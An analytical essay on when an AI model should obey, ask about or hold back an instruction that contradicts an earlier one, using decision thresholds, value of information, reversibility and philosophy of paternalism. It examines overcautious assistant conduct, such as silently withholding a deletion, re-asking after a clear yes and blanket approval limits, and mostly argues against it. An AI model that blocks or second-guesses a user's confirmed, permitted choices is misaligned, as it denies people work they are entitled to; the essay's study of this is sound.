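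Chow found that a classifier's errors can be estimated from its rejections if its probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the classifier rejects anything below 80% confidence, and lowering the limit slightly means 100 fewer rejections. Those 100 cases all had a confidence of about 80%, so the change adds about 20 errors. An assistant rejects a case by asking a question, so its designer can estimate the errors by counting questions, without finding out what each user meant.

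Chow's machine incurs the same penalty for every rejection, whatever happens to the character afterwards. That assumption does not hold for an assistant that asks, because the question goes back to the person who made the slip.

### When people confirm their own slips

Let $r$ be the *catch rate*, the share of slips that a person notices and corrects when asked to confirm. Assume that people who meant the instruction always say yes, and that the assistant obeys a yes. Asking about a revision still costs $k$, but asking about a slip now costs $k + (1-r)L_s$, because a user who misses the slip loses the photos anyway. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives the two thresholds for a classifier whose rejections cost different amounts in different classes. Putting these costs into its formulas yields the new asking range:

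$$\frac{k + (1-r)L_s}{L_r + (1-r)L_s} < p < 1 - \frac{k}{rL_s}$$

An assistant that asks about all 1,000 contradictions now loses $200 + 5{,}000(1-r)$. The best rule that never asks lost 579 with evidence of strength $d' = 2$, so asking every time is better only if $r$ is above about 0.92. Asking selectively does better than either, as the next table shows for the same evidence:

| Catch rate $r$ | Asks when $p$ is between | Questions per 1,000 | Loss, asking in this range | Loss, asking every time |
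|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20.0% and 99.8% | 743 | 170 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 86.7% and 99.8% | 649 | 291 | 450 |
| 0.90 | 92.7% and 99.8% | 584 | 354 | 700 |
| 0.80 | 96.2% and 99.8% | 485 | 433 | 1,200 |
| 0.50 | 98.4% and 99.6% | 258 | 544 | 2,700 |

At a catch rate of 0.9, asking every time is worse than never asking, but asking only in the right range cuts the loss from 579 to 354. Questions remain useful even for quite inattentive users, because the range disappears only when $r$ falls to $k/k_{\max}$, about 0.20 here.

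Nearly all the movement is in the lower threshold. Near the upper threshold, the assistant would obey if it didn't ask, so missing a slip after asking does no extra harm. Near the lower threshold, it would hold back if it didn't ask, so missing a slip loses photos that would otherwise have been saved.

The user who had complained about the 2014 folder gave an instruction that was 56% likely to be a revision. If $r = 0.95$ and the user answers yes, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 96%, still below the 99% needed to delete the folder. The assistant should leave the folder alone whatever the answer, so it gains nothing by asking. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same limit for tuberculosis tests. Below the testing threshold, even a positive result leaves the disease too unlikely to treat. The paper's formulas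 match the ones above with $k = 0$.

An assistant that asks a question and then ignores a plain yes would be infuriating. The calculation also overstates the benefit of holding back, because it counts every slip that the assistant holds back as caught, even though people can repeat a slip. If people repeat slips as often as they confirm them, holding back also loses $(1-r)L_s$ on each slip. That term cancels from the comparison with asking, and the lower threshold returns to $k/L_r$, or 20%. With $r = 0.95$, the right lower threshold could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 87%, depending on whether holding back catches more slips than asking does.

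### A condition for noisy answers

Hossain and colleagues prove a more general-looking result about wrong answers. In their model a question costs $\kappa$, measured in units of one error, and the answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Asking every time beats every rule that never asks when

$$\kappa + \varepsilon < \text{the error rate of the best rule that never asks}$$

With equal base rates, that error rate is half of one minus the total variation distance. The distance was 0.56 for the evidence in the thousand contradictions, so the error rate would be 0.22. If the loss from a question were a twentieth of the loss from an error, asking would reduce the expected loss as long as fewer than 17% of answers were wrong. If the assistant asks only in some cases, the optimal policy is again Chow's rule, with $\kappa + \varepsilon$ in place of $c$.

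The proof assumes that the two kinds of case are equally common, that the two errors are equally bad, and that answers are equally unreliable in both kinds of case. None of these assumptions holds for the photo folder. The third fails because wrong answers come mostly from people who made a slip and say yes. Hossain and colleagues stress that the third assumption is essential, because without it the loss from asking depends on $p$. The loss does depend on $p$ in the calculation with $r$, which is why the lower threshold moved so much.

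"Slip or Change of Mind" also warns against reading the theorem as evidence that real answers are accurate. Its definition of a genuine change of preference depends partly on what the user confirms, so confirming a change is correct almost by definition. But whether an instruction was a slip depends on what the user meant when typing it, and a user can sincerely confirm an instruction that was a slip.

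### Value of information

The assistant may have several questions to choose from and more than two possible answers to each. The *value of information*, a concept that decision theorists developed in the 1960s, covers this general case. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to assistants built on language models. Let $b$ be the assistant's current beliefs about what the user wants, and let $V(b)$ be the expected utility of the best action given those beliefs. After the answer $y$ to a question $q$, the beliefs become $b_y$. The value of the question is

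$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) \; - \; V(b)$$

The sum is the expected utility of acting after hearing the answer, and $V(b)$ is the expected utility of acting now. The assistant subtracts each question's cost from its value and asks the question with the largest positive result. If none is positive, it acts on what it already believes.

With a perfectly reliable yes or no, the value is the expected loss that the question removes, which is the smaller of $pL_r$ and $(1-p)L_s$. The table compares deleting the photo folder with merely opening it. It assumes that opening the wrong folder costs 0.2, the same as one question:

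| Probability of revision | Value of asking before deleting | Value of asking before opening |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| 99.9% | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

Asking a question before a deletion is most valuable when the assistant is about 99% confident that the user meant the instruction, because obeying and holding back then look equally good. Before opening a folder, the value of asking never reaches 0.2. At 50%, the assistant can't tell which year the user meant, but it should still open the 2024 folder because the user can close it again.

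An assistant that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure which reading is right will ask which folder to open when it is 50% sure, even though a wrong guess does little harm, and will delete a folder without asking when it is 95% sure, even though a mistake could do much more. Dong and colleagues criticise confidence thresholds for this reason, and because a designer has to tune them again for each task. Their own method matched or beat the best tuned rule in 18 of 20 test conditions. The memory system of Hossain and colleagues uses the kind of threshold they criticise. It asks when its probabilities are spread widely enough over six possible actions, regardless of how much harm a wrong action would do.

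To calculate the formula, the assistant must predict what the user would say. Dong and colleagues have a language model list the possible intentions with their probabilities, simulate the user's answer under each one, and revise the probabilities after each simulated answer. To keep the sum short, they allow only questions with a fixed set of answers. Any error in the simulation carries over into the result. If the simulated user always notices their own slips, $r$ is in effect set to 1, and the method will give far too much weight to a yes.

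### What to ask

The wording of a question affects both $k$ and $r$. "Delete the folder?" is quick to answer, but it repeats none of the details that could reveal a slip. The assistant could instead state the consequence ("This will permanently delete 3,100 photos from 2024, which you asked me to keep. Go ahead?") or offer both readings ("Delete the 2024 folder, or did you mean 2014?"). These longer questions take more time to read and presumably catch more slips.

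The model shows how much extra reading a better question can justify. Raising the catch rate by $\Delta r$ reduces the expected loss by $(1-p)L_s\,\Delta r$. At $p = 95\%$, raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 reduces the expected loss by 0.75, nearly four times the loss from asking the short question. At 99.7%, the same improvement reduces the expected loss by about 0.04, so the assistant should keep the question short.

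Offering both readings also lets the user settle the matter in one exchange, by answering "2014". If the assistant only asks "Delete the 2024 folder?", a no saves the photos, but the assistant still has to find out what the user wanted. In Norman's van, "The window or the mirror?" would probably have ended the confusion. This wording depends on having a plausible alternative to offer. If the assistant suggests the wrong folder, the user has to read about something irrelevant, and some users who meant 2024 may pick the suggestion by mistake. The calculation with $r$ assumes that they never do.

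A user who means both instructions, one for the phone and one for the archive drive, can't answer a yes-or-no question well, but can answer "Delete it everywhere, or only from the phone?"

People's answers also contain more information than yes or no. "Yes, I've copied them to the other drive" is stronger evidence of a revision than a "yep" typed half a second after the question. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that doctors who reduce a graded test result to positive or negative test too rarely, because the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. By the same reasoning, an assistant that treats every yes the same undervalues its questions. If an instruction is suspicious, the assistant could act on a considered yes and follow up on a hasty one.

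### Each question affects the next

So far $r$ has been fixed, but people may stop reading questions that they almost always answer the same way. Selective asking makes this more likely. At a catch rate of 0.9, the assistant in the earlier table asks 584 questions, and only about 10 of them concern slips. A user who said yes without reading would be right 98% of the time, compared with 95% if the assistant asked about everything, because it holds back on the most suspicious instructions instead of asking about them.

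The cost of a question should therefore include how much it weakens later ones. Suppose the user will face another 600 questions, 10 of them about slips, and each question lowers the catch rate for all later ones by 0.01 percentage points. One more question then adds an expected loss of 0.0001 × 10 × 100 = 0.1, which raises its full cost from 0.2 to 0.3. The true rate of decline would have to be measured by experiment, and it may not be constant.

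Designers sometimes limit questions with a quota. Hossain and colleagues set their system to ask at most once in every twelve interactions. A quota protects the user's attention, but the assistant still has to choose which questions to ask, and the value of information is a better guide than uncertainty alone. The assistant should drop questions whose expected benefit barely exceeds the burden of asking. At $r = 0.9$, raising $k$ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the upper threshold from 99.78% to 99.67%, which is enough for the assistant to obey the user who wrote "I know I said to keep 2024, but delete the photo folder" without asking whether they meant it.

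## Theory: how stakes and reversibility move the threshold

The examples so far have put the loss from executing a slip, $L_s$, at 100. That figure combines how much the photos matter, whether anyone can get them back, and how much work that takes. Let $D$ be the damage if the photos are gone for good, $q$ the chance that a slip ends that way, and $c$ the cost of repair when recovery succeeds. Then

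$$L_s = qD + (1-q)c$$

If the assistant erases the only copy, $q = 1$ and $L_s = D = 100$. A backup lowers $q$, and an easy way to restore from it lowers $c$.

An irreversible act can be trivial. Deleting a temporary file may be permanent, but if $D$ is 0.1 the threshold is only 0.1/1.1, or 9%. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time passes. He says the word can mean either losing the flexibility to choose later or losing something unique. Family photos have a high $D$ because nobody can buy another copy.

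### Scale and ratio

Suppose the folder matters twice as much, so that both losses double to $L_s = 200$ and $L_r = 2$. The threshold stays at 99% because it depends only on the ratio of the losses.

Scale matters when the assistant can ask, because the cost of a question stays at 0.2. Doubling both losses raises the most a question can be worth from 0.99 to 1.98 and widens the asking range from 20%–99.8% to 10%–99.9%. If both losses are instead a tenth of their original size, a question is never worth more than 0.099, so the assistant should never ask. Reversibility, unlike scale, changes the ratio of the losses, because it reduces $L_s$ and leaves $L_r$ roughly the same.

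### The folder with a recycle bin

Now suppose the assistant moves the folder to a recycle bin that empties after 30 days. Restoring it costs the user 0.5, half as much as repeating a request, and 1% of slips go unnoticed until the bin has emptied. Then

$$L_s = 0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 0.5 \approx 1.5$$

The threshold falls from 99% to 1.5/2.5, or 60%. With evidence of strength $d' = 2$, the assistant should now execute about 30 of the 50 slips instead of 2, and block 11 revisions instead of 411. The total loss per thousand contradictions falls from about 579 to about 57. Even an assistant that ignored the evidence and always obeyed would lose only 75.

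The assumption that users notice 99% of slips in time does most of the work here. The next table varies it:

| Slips noticed too late | $L_s$ | Threshold | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 60% | 57 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 91% | 218 |
| 50% | 50.3 | 98% | 461 |
| 100% | 100 | 99% | 579 |

The bin doesn't help if it always empties before the user notices the photos are gone. Companies choose recovery periods with this in mind. InfoQ (2025) describes a Netflix deletion platform that can recover data for 30 days, and Gmail's trash keeps messages equally long. According to *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how Google's engineers prevent and repair data loss, people report or detect most account hijackings and data integrity problems within 60 days. People probably take longer to notice missing photos, because they open their email every day, while some look at an old album only once a year.

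The assistant can shorten the delay by telling the user where the folder went and sending a reminder shortly before the bin empties. If reminders cut the share of slips noticed too late from 10% to 1%, they save about 160 per thousand contradictions, minus the nuisance of reading the reminders.

### An undo command may not undo everything

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or agent must have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. An email fails the last condition as soon as its recipient reads it, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

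Small technical differences can also decide whether recovery works. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab, and reopened it with the browser's command. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. An assistant that assigned one value of $q$ to "close tab" would be wrong much of the time.

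Restoring the earlier state can destroy work. In another of their experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed it. Rolling back the whole file erased the later change in all eight trials. A method that merged the two versions kept the later change when it was in a separate paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. If a user restores last month's version of a shared album, $c$ therefore includes the loss of everything other people have added since.

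Repair also becomes harder with time. Google's engineers note that references to damaged data multiply and that format changes make old backups harder to use, so even a successful recovery takes more work after two months than after two days.

Good design can considerably reduce the work lost in a repair. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) tested agents whose users changed their instructions midway through tasks such as arranging a trip. An agent that undid everything and started again discarded an average of 11.4 completed steps per run. One that went back only to the earliest conflicting step it could not exactly undo discarded 0.8, with results of about the same quality. The tools were simulated, so real bookings might be harder to undo.

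### Raise the threshold, ask, or make the act reversible

A designer who worries about executed slips can demand more certainty, ask more questions, or make mistakes easier to reverse. The table compares these remedies for the same thousand contradictions, assuming $d' = 2$ and, where the assistant asks, that users catch 90% of the slips they are asked about:

| Policy | Questions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
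| Obey whenever a revision is more likely than a slip | 0 | 3,400 |
| Raise the threshold to 99% | 0 | 579 |
| Ask in the best range | 584 | 354 |
| Use the recycle bin, with a 60% threshold | 0 | 57 |
| Use the bin and ask in the best range | 74 | 46 |

The bin keeps the loss low because only users who made a slip have to do anything. Asking all 1,000 users adds 200 to the loss, while restoring 50 folders adds 25. The bin also makes the loss less sensitive to how carefully people read. When the catch rate falls from 100% to 90%, the loss rises from 170 to 354 without the bin, but only from 42 to 46 with it.

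Aza Raskin, in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, argues for undo because people who click "Okay" countless times come to do it without thinking, and a louder warning only makes them hurry to dismiss it. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, agrees and would abolish confirmation boxes altogether. That goes too far for actions that can't be undone, where a question that catches even a modest share of mistakes can prevent a serious loss.

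Keeping deleted data can also do harm. If the assistant uses the bin only for contradictory deletions, the bin prevents as much harm as 522 repeated requests over 969 deletions, or about 0.54 per deletion. The bin is worth using unless keeping a folder for another 30 days does more than about half as much harm as making the user repeat a request. For the user who is about to sell a laptop, it does far more harm than that, since the buyer may find the private photos in the bin.

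Undo takes several forms, which suit different actions:

- Soft deletion hides data and erases it later. It suits files and messages, as long as keeping them does no harm.
- Delayed execution suits actions that nobody can take back. Gmail's "undo send" works by holding the message for several seconds, as Matuschak, in *Prefer undo to confirmation steps*, notes. If senders notice half of their slips in that time, $L_s$ halves and the threshold barely moves, from 99% to 98%, but the total loss falls by a fifth.
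- Staged execution puts the reversible steps first. The assistant could move the photos off the phone today and erase them next week. Horvitz recommends "doing less" under uncertainty: when LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing.
- Backups cover losses that the other methods miss, but only if somebody has tested restoring them. A synchronised copy is not a backup, because a mistaken deletion spreads to every device.

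Raising the threshold is best when the act is irreversible, the user is unavailable, and leaving things alone does little harm. Asking is best when the act is irreversible and an attentive user can answer quickly. Making the act reversible is best when people notice slips before the recovery period ends and keeping the old state is safe. Zhai and colleagues emphasise that better planning cannot undo the harm of an irreversible act once the agent has performed it. Developers have to change the tools instead. Few researchers have worked on this problem. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and a way to undo effects outside the agent's memory in even fewer.

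### The value of waiting

Holding back can be temporary, and the assistant may learn something in the meantime. Economists have analysed this situation for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knew how valuable it would be if left alone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who preserve the forest this year can still build the road next year, but they can't bring the forest back once they have built the road. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often.

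A two-day example shows why. Suppose the probability of a revision is 99.5%, above the 99% threshold. Deleting the folder today has an expected loss of 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, and keeping it permanently has an expected loss of 0.995, so under the simple rule the assistant should delete it. Now suppose that by tomorrow the assistant will know whether the instruction was a slip, perhaps because the user will be working with the photos. If the instruction was a revision, waiting a day causes a loss of 0.1.

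| Choice today | Loss if a revision | Loss if a slip | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Keep for good | 1 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Wait a day, then decide | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Waiting is best because the assistant can use tomorrow's information only if the folder still exists. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this benefit, the *option value*, as

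$$\text{option value} = E[\max(\text{keep}, \text{delete})] - \max(E[\text{keep}], E[\text{delete}])$$

The first term is the expected result of choosing tomorrow with the new information, and the second is the result of choosing tomorrow without it. With losses counted as negative, these are 0 and −0.5, so the option value is 0.5. It can't be negative, because a decision-maker can ignore what they learn, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

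The assistant should delete today only if the loss from waiting exceeds this value. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the same rule for companies deciding when to invest. If a day's delay causes a loss of $w$, the threshold for deleting today is $L_s/(L_s+w)$, which is 99.9% here. This is the usual formula with the loss from a day's delay in place of the loss from a refusal.

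The gain from waiting depends on learning something. OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that there is "nothing to be gained by delay" if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Suppose that only 10% of slips come to light by tomorrow and that the assistant deletes the folder if it hears nothing. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.55, slightly worse than deleting now. Waiting breaks even when about 20% of slips come to light. An assistant that pauses for a fixed time while the user is asleep learns nothing from the delay.

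Reversibility removes most of the reason to wait. With the recycle bin, deleting today has an expected loss of 0.005 × 1.5, or less than 0.01, because the user can still reverse the choice tomorrow. The expected loss from waiting is more than ten times as large.

### When delay is irreversible

Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the case for precaution as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. But freezing the status quo is not always possible. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where acting commits money that can't be recovered, while waiting allows further warming.

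Suppose a user tells an assistant in the morning not to submit a grant application, then at 11:50 p.m. tells it to submit. The portal closes at midnight. If the user typed the name of the wrong application and the assistant submits it, the user can withdraw it the next day, with a loss of 5. If the user changed their mind and the assistant holds back, they lose the chance of the grant, which is worth 200 to them. The threshold is 5/205, or about 2%, so the assistant should submit even if it strongly suspects a slip.

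It could still ask, as long as it submits at 11:58 if no one replies. In general, when a question goes unanswered, the assistant should do what it would have done if it could not ask.

If both errors are irreversible, with $L_s = L_r = 100$, the threshold is 50%. Asking the user could then reduce the expected loss by up to 50, which is enough to justify a phone call.

### Stopping and starting

Suppose the user has told the assistant to delete the 2024 folder and, while the deletion is running, writes "Stop, keep it." This also contradicts an earlier instruction, but the losses are reversed. If the message was a slip, perhaps because the user meant to stop a different job, and the assistant stops, the user has to restart the deletion, a loss of 1. If the user has changed their mind and the assistant carries on, the photos are gone, a loss of 100. The threshold is therefore 1/101, so to stop,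 the assistant needs only about 1% confidence that the user has changed their mind, compared with about 99% to start deleting.

The assistant should also pause before it asks whether to continue. If a twentieth of the photos disappear while the user reads and answers the question, asking first causes a loss of about 5 when the instruction is a revision. Pausing first preserves nearly everything.

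The rule depends on the effects of stopping, not on the word "stop". Halting a software update halfway can leave a computer unable to start, so the assistant should continue to the next safe point and pause there. "Stop the nightly backups" destroys nothing at the time, but it raises $q$ for every later slip. The assistant should treat that instruction, and one to empty the recycle bin, as it would a risky deletion. Some instructions to start something deserve a low threshold. For example, if a user who had switched off the smoke alarm says to turn it back on, the assistant should do so.

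### Very large losses

Suppose the instruction would erase a company's only customer database, with $L_s = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $L_r = 1$. The threshold is then 99.9999%. No designer could check that an assistant's probabilities are accurate to one part in a million, and the asking range includes practically every instruction.

A single yes is not enough either. The user who mentioned the earlier instruction started with odds of 380 to 1 in favour of a revision. If people catch 95% of their slips when asked, a yes multiplies those odds by 20, to 7,600 to 1. The rule requires a million to 1, which would take three independent checks of the same quality, and asking the same distracted person three times does not make the checks independent. For operations that are dangerous and irreversible but not urgent, a column in MSDN Magazine (2018) suggests that software require a second person's agreement.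 This is a better check because a colleague who did not make the slip may notice it.

A reliable backup helps more. If it fails once in 10,000 cases, the expected permanent loss drops from a million to 100. If we ignore the time and effort of restoring from it, the threshold is back to 99%.

The assumption that $L_r = 1$ may also be wrong when the stakes are this high. The company may be erasing the database because intruders are copying it. If holding back would mean a loss of $L_r = 10{,}000$, the threshold is 99% even without a backup. In an essay on the precautionary principle, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster, but argues that universal precaution would forbid every option, "including no step at all", because there are risks on all sides. An assistant should therefore consider the worst result of refusing as carefully as the worst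 result of obeying.

### Losses that fall on other people

If the 2024 folder is a shared family album, $L_s$ has to include what the photos are worth to everyone who uses it. Suppose the user would lose 20 and three relatives would lose 60 each. Counting the relatives' losses as well as the user's raises the threshold from 95% to 99.5%.

Asking the user solves only part of this problem. The user's confirmation is evidence that the instruction was not a slip, but it does not mean the relatives agree. The user can risk losing their own photos in exchange for a quicker assistant, but cannot accept that risk for a sister who doesn't know the assistant exists. For a shared album, the assistant could remove the folder from the user's own devices and leave the shared copy alone, or ask the other owners. A deliberate deletion would also harm the other owners, so the assistant needs a rule about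 who may delete shared things as well as an estimate of what the user meant.

### Small steps that add up

An assistant that judges each act separately can reach an irreversible result through steps that all look harmless. Suppose there are three copies of the 2024 folder. Deleting the first or second is harmless because a copy remains, but deleting the last has an $L_s$ of 100. The assistant therefore has to account for what it has already done when it calculates the loss from the next act. It also has to know what other programs have done, since one of them may have deleted a copy.

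Gradual losses are harder to repair because people notice them late. In a study of 19 data recovery efforts at Google, the hardest involved low-level corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went into use. A bin with limited space has a similar weakness, since each newly deleted item may push out an older one before its 30 days are up.

Different kinds of steps can also combine to cause harm. Reading a private file is reversible, and opening a web page seems to be, but an agent that does both may reveal the file's contents in the page request. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that requests approval before an agent contacts an unapproved destination in a session where it has already read data. They applied it to recorded runs, some of which contained attacks. It would have requested approval for the harmful action in all 29 of the attacks they could trace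 to a particular step, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguished reading from writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have added nine requests to the 1,895 that the simpler rule made. The whole improvement came from treating the opening of a web page as a possible leak, so it may not carry over to other kinds of accumulation.

### Averages, risk aversion and fixed limits

All these thresholds minimise the average loss, but a user might reject that aim. Many people would accept nuisances that add up to 3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing photos worth 100, although the average loss from the gamble is only 1. To respect that preference, the assistant would have to value the photos at 300 or more, which raises the threshold from 99.0% to 99.7%.

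Whether this correction is legitimate depends on what $L_s$ measures. Fisher notes that if benefits are in units of utility, maximising their expected value is the same as maximising expected utility. If 100 is the price of having the photos restored, a cautious user has reason to add to it. If 100 already expresses how bad the loss would be for that user, adding more counts the same concern twice.

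A company that runs an assistant for millions of people has a further reason for caution, because copies of one model may all misread the same phrase. Averages are less reassuring when errors are not independent. A fault that deletes 10,000 folders in a day could do more than 10,000 times the harm of one deletion, because it would overwhelm the people who restore them.

The alternative is a fixed limit. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest that an agent should never perform those in the most severe class without explicit authorisation, however confident it is. The main argument for such a rule is that it doesn't rely on the assistant's probability estimates, which are hardest to check where errors do the most damage. Auditors can also see whether an agent has broken it.

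The argument against a blanket limit is that it ignores the harm of holding back, which can be greater than the harm of acting. Its boundary is also hard to draw. When a reviewer assessed 148 tools with AI help, only 75 of the ratings matched the draft register, and 67 were more severe. The draft put 115 of 536 tools in the most severe class, so a blanket limit could produce many requests for approval. A narrower limit on erasing backups and emptying recycle bins would interrupt people far less often and would protect the means of reversing everything else.

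## Philosophical argument: the cost of questioning a person's change of mind

Most of the examples so far have set the loss from a blocked revision, $L_r$, at 1, the nuisance of repeating a request. Someone whose assistant disregards a considered decision may feel they have lost more than a few seconds. Philosophers who write about paternalism, roughly interference with people for their own good, have tried to explain what else such a person loses and when interference is acceptable anyway.

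### What a blocked revision costs

Suppose the user looked through the 2024 photos, told the assistant to delete them, and finds the folder still there a day later. The user now has to work out what happened and give the instruction again. The delay is harmless if the folder only takes up disk space, but serious if the laptop now belongs to somebody else.

Being doubted is also insulting. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), argues that this insult is what makes paternalism wrong. On this account, a paternalistic act offers a person some benefit while implying that somebody else knows better what is good for them. The act needs neither force nor a condescending motive. Cornell applies the account to laws, which rarely have a single intention behind them, so it can also apply to software whose designer never thought about this particular user. The implication is insulting even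 when it is correct, just as a stranger who tells you that you dress badly insults you even if it is true. Good motives don't remove the insult either, although Fox (2019) argues that care and concern make a paternalist less blameworthy.

The meaning of an act depends on what else could explain it. In one of Cornell's examples, a woman who doesn't return a call seems uninterested, until it turns out that she was having her wisdom teeth out. Likewise, "You told me to keep everything from 2024" gives the user an innocent reason for the question, whereas "Are you sure? Many people regret deleting photos" suggests that the user can't be trusted with their own photos. Cornell thinks people should tolerate some questioning, because everyone makes mistakes, but that they may object to persistent nagging. If so, the tenth question is more insulting than the first, and a fixed cost of asking, $k$,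 understates the harm of asking often.

The user also loses some control over their own affairs when an assistant waits for them to repeat a request. Waiting seems to leave the final decision with the user, but a user who doesn't know that the folder is still there has no reason to repeat the request. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which examines whether users can revise an earlier direction to an assistant, notes that having the final choice over an AI system's output does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out.

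A user who expects obstruction may also stop asking for changes. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg warns that adults who are treated as children eventually become like children. An assistant that resists changes presumably has a milder effect, but the effect can reinforce itself. Suppose users give up on half of the 950 revisions in the thousand contradictions but still make the same 50 slips. Slips then rise from 5% to 9.5% of contradictions, and the likelihood ratio the assistant needs before it obeys doubles from 5.3 to 10.5. The assistant therefore blocks more revisions, which discourages users further. The designer may never notice, because there is no record of the requests users decide not to make.

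Some of these losses come from the question itself and belong in $k$, while others come from being blocked and belong in $L_r$. The distinction affects what the assistant should do. If loss of control raises $L_r$ from 1 to 5, the threshold for an assistant that can't ask falls from 99% to about 95%, and an assistant that can ask should do so when the probability of revision is between 4% and 99.8%. If users instead find questions insulting and $k$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the asking range shrinks to between 50% and 99.5%. A complaint that "the assistant doesn't respect my decisions" could be about either problem, so the designer needs to find out which.

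### The man on the unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines an officer who sees a man about to cross a bridge that the officer knows to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the officer may seize him and turn him back. Mill says this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn the man and let him decide, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

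The file assistant usually faces a risk rather than a certainty, and it can usually warn the user, who has just sent it a message. The officer's reason for using force applies only in unusual cases, such as when a deletion is already running and the user has walked away. Mill's exception for absorption seems to fit, since many of Norman's slips happened while people were thinking about something else. But the assistant has only a line of text, so it cannot observe the user's state as the officer can observe the man's.

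Feinberg turned Mill's example into a general rule. The state may prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if the state has to intervene temporarily to find out whether the conduct is voluntary. Philosophers call this view *soft paternalism*. *Hard paternalism* also allows the state to overrule some fully voluntary choices.

Feinberg's closest example to a slip is a person who sprinkles arsenic on scrambled eggs, thinking it is salt, and so chooses something they did not mean to choose. Another example is a man about to chop off his own hand with an ax. A policeman who sees him may stop him by force, because hardly anyone would choose such a thing voluntarily. A tribunal then investigates whether the choice is really his, without judging whether it is wise, and must let him go ahead if the evidence shows that he is calm and competent and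 still wants to do it.

Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg's later work as requiring a choice to be more voluntary when the harm is larger and harder to reverse. The threshold formula similarly requires more confidence as $L_s$ grows, but the assistant's probability describes how much it knows about the choice, while voluntariness is a feature of the choice itself. For example, a hasty decision to delete the photos may not be fully voluntary, but it is still a revision.

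The analogy with the ax is imperfect because people delete photos every day. If 95% of contradictions are revisions, the assistant has no strong reason to presume that this one is involuntary. That would be a good objection to locking the folder for a month, but a question that takes a few seconds interferes so little that it needs much less justification.

### One question, silence and a second question

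Asking once therefore fits soft paternalism well. A question also need not reduce the user's control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose power over their own decisions when they use language models, includes clarifying questions among the ways an assistant can direct people back to their values and judgment. A question such as "Did you mean 2024 or 2014?" does this on a small scale.

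Silently holding back doesn't fit the bridge example, because it is like the officer gripping the man's arm and never explaining why. The man can't show that he knows about the bridge, because nobody has told him that this is the issue. If the assistant says "I haven't deleted the folder, because you told me to keep it", the user can answer, so the interference works much like a question.

Once the user has answered clearly, soft paternalism requires the assistant to obey. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow written principles, includes a similar principle that the model should state the risks and then respect the user's choice. This requirement to obey conflicts with the earlier result for the user who had complained about the 2014 folder. Even after that user said yes, the probability of a revision was 96%, which was too low to justify the deletion.

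But that calculation still counts a blocked revision as a loss of 1, which assumes that refusing a confirmed instruction is no worse than missing it the first time. If the refusal is at least four times as bad, the assistant should also obey under the formula. Four times seems a modest estimate of how much worse it is to ask a person what they want and then disregard the reply.

A second question can be reasonable if the first answer was hasty or unclear. But an assistant that asks again after the user has answered "Yes, all of 2024" is refusing the instruction while appearing to consult them.

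### Is a confirmation request paternalistic?

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and it is done only because of a belief that it will improve that person's welfare or promote their interests or values.

A confirmation request that stops the deletion until the user replies interferes slightly, because it puts a condition on what the user can do. A notice that the folder has gone to the recycle bin, with a button to restore it, hardly interferes. A user who switched confirmations on has consented to them, but one who has never seen the setting probably hasn't.

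The condition about motive is the hardest to apply. An assistant that checks for a slip is trying to find out what the user wants in order to do it. Arneson says that restrictions meant to give effect to people's own current view of their good are not paternalistic. Dworkin's wording is broader. Catching a slip promotes the user's interests, so a compulsory confirmation that the user never agreed to is mildly paternalistic on Dworkin's wording, but not on Arneson's. An assistant that keeps the photos because it predicts the user will regret deleting them is paternalistic on both.

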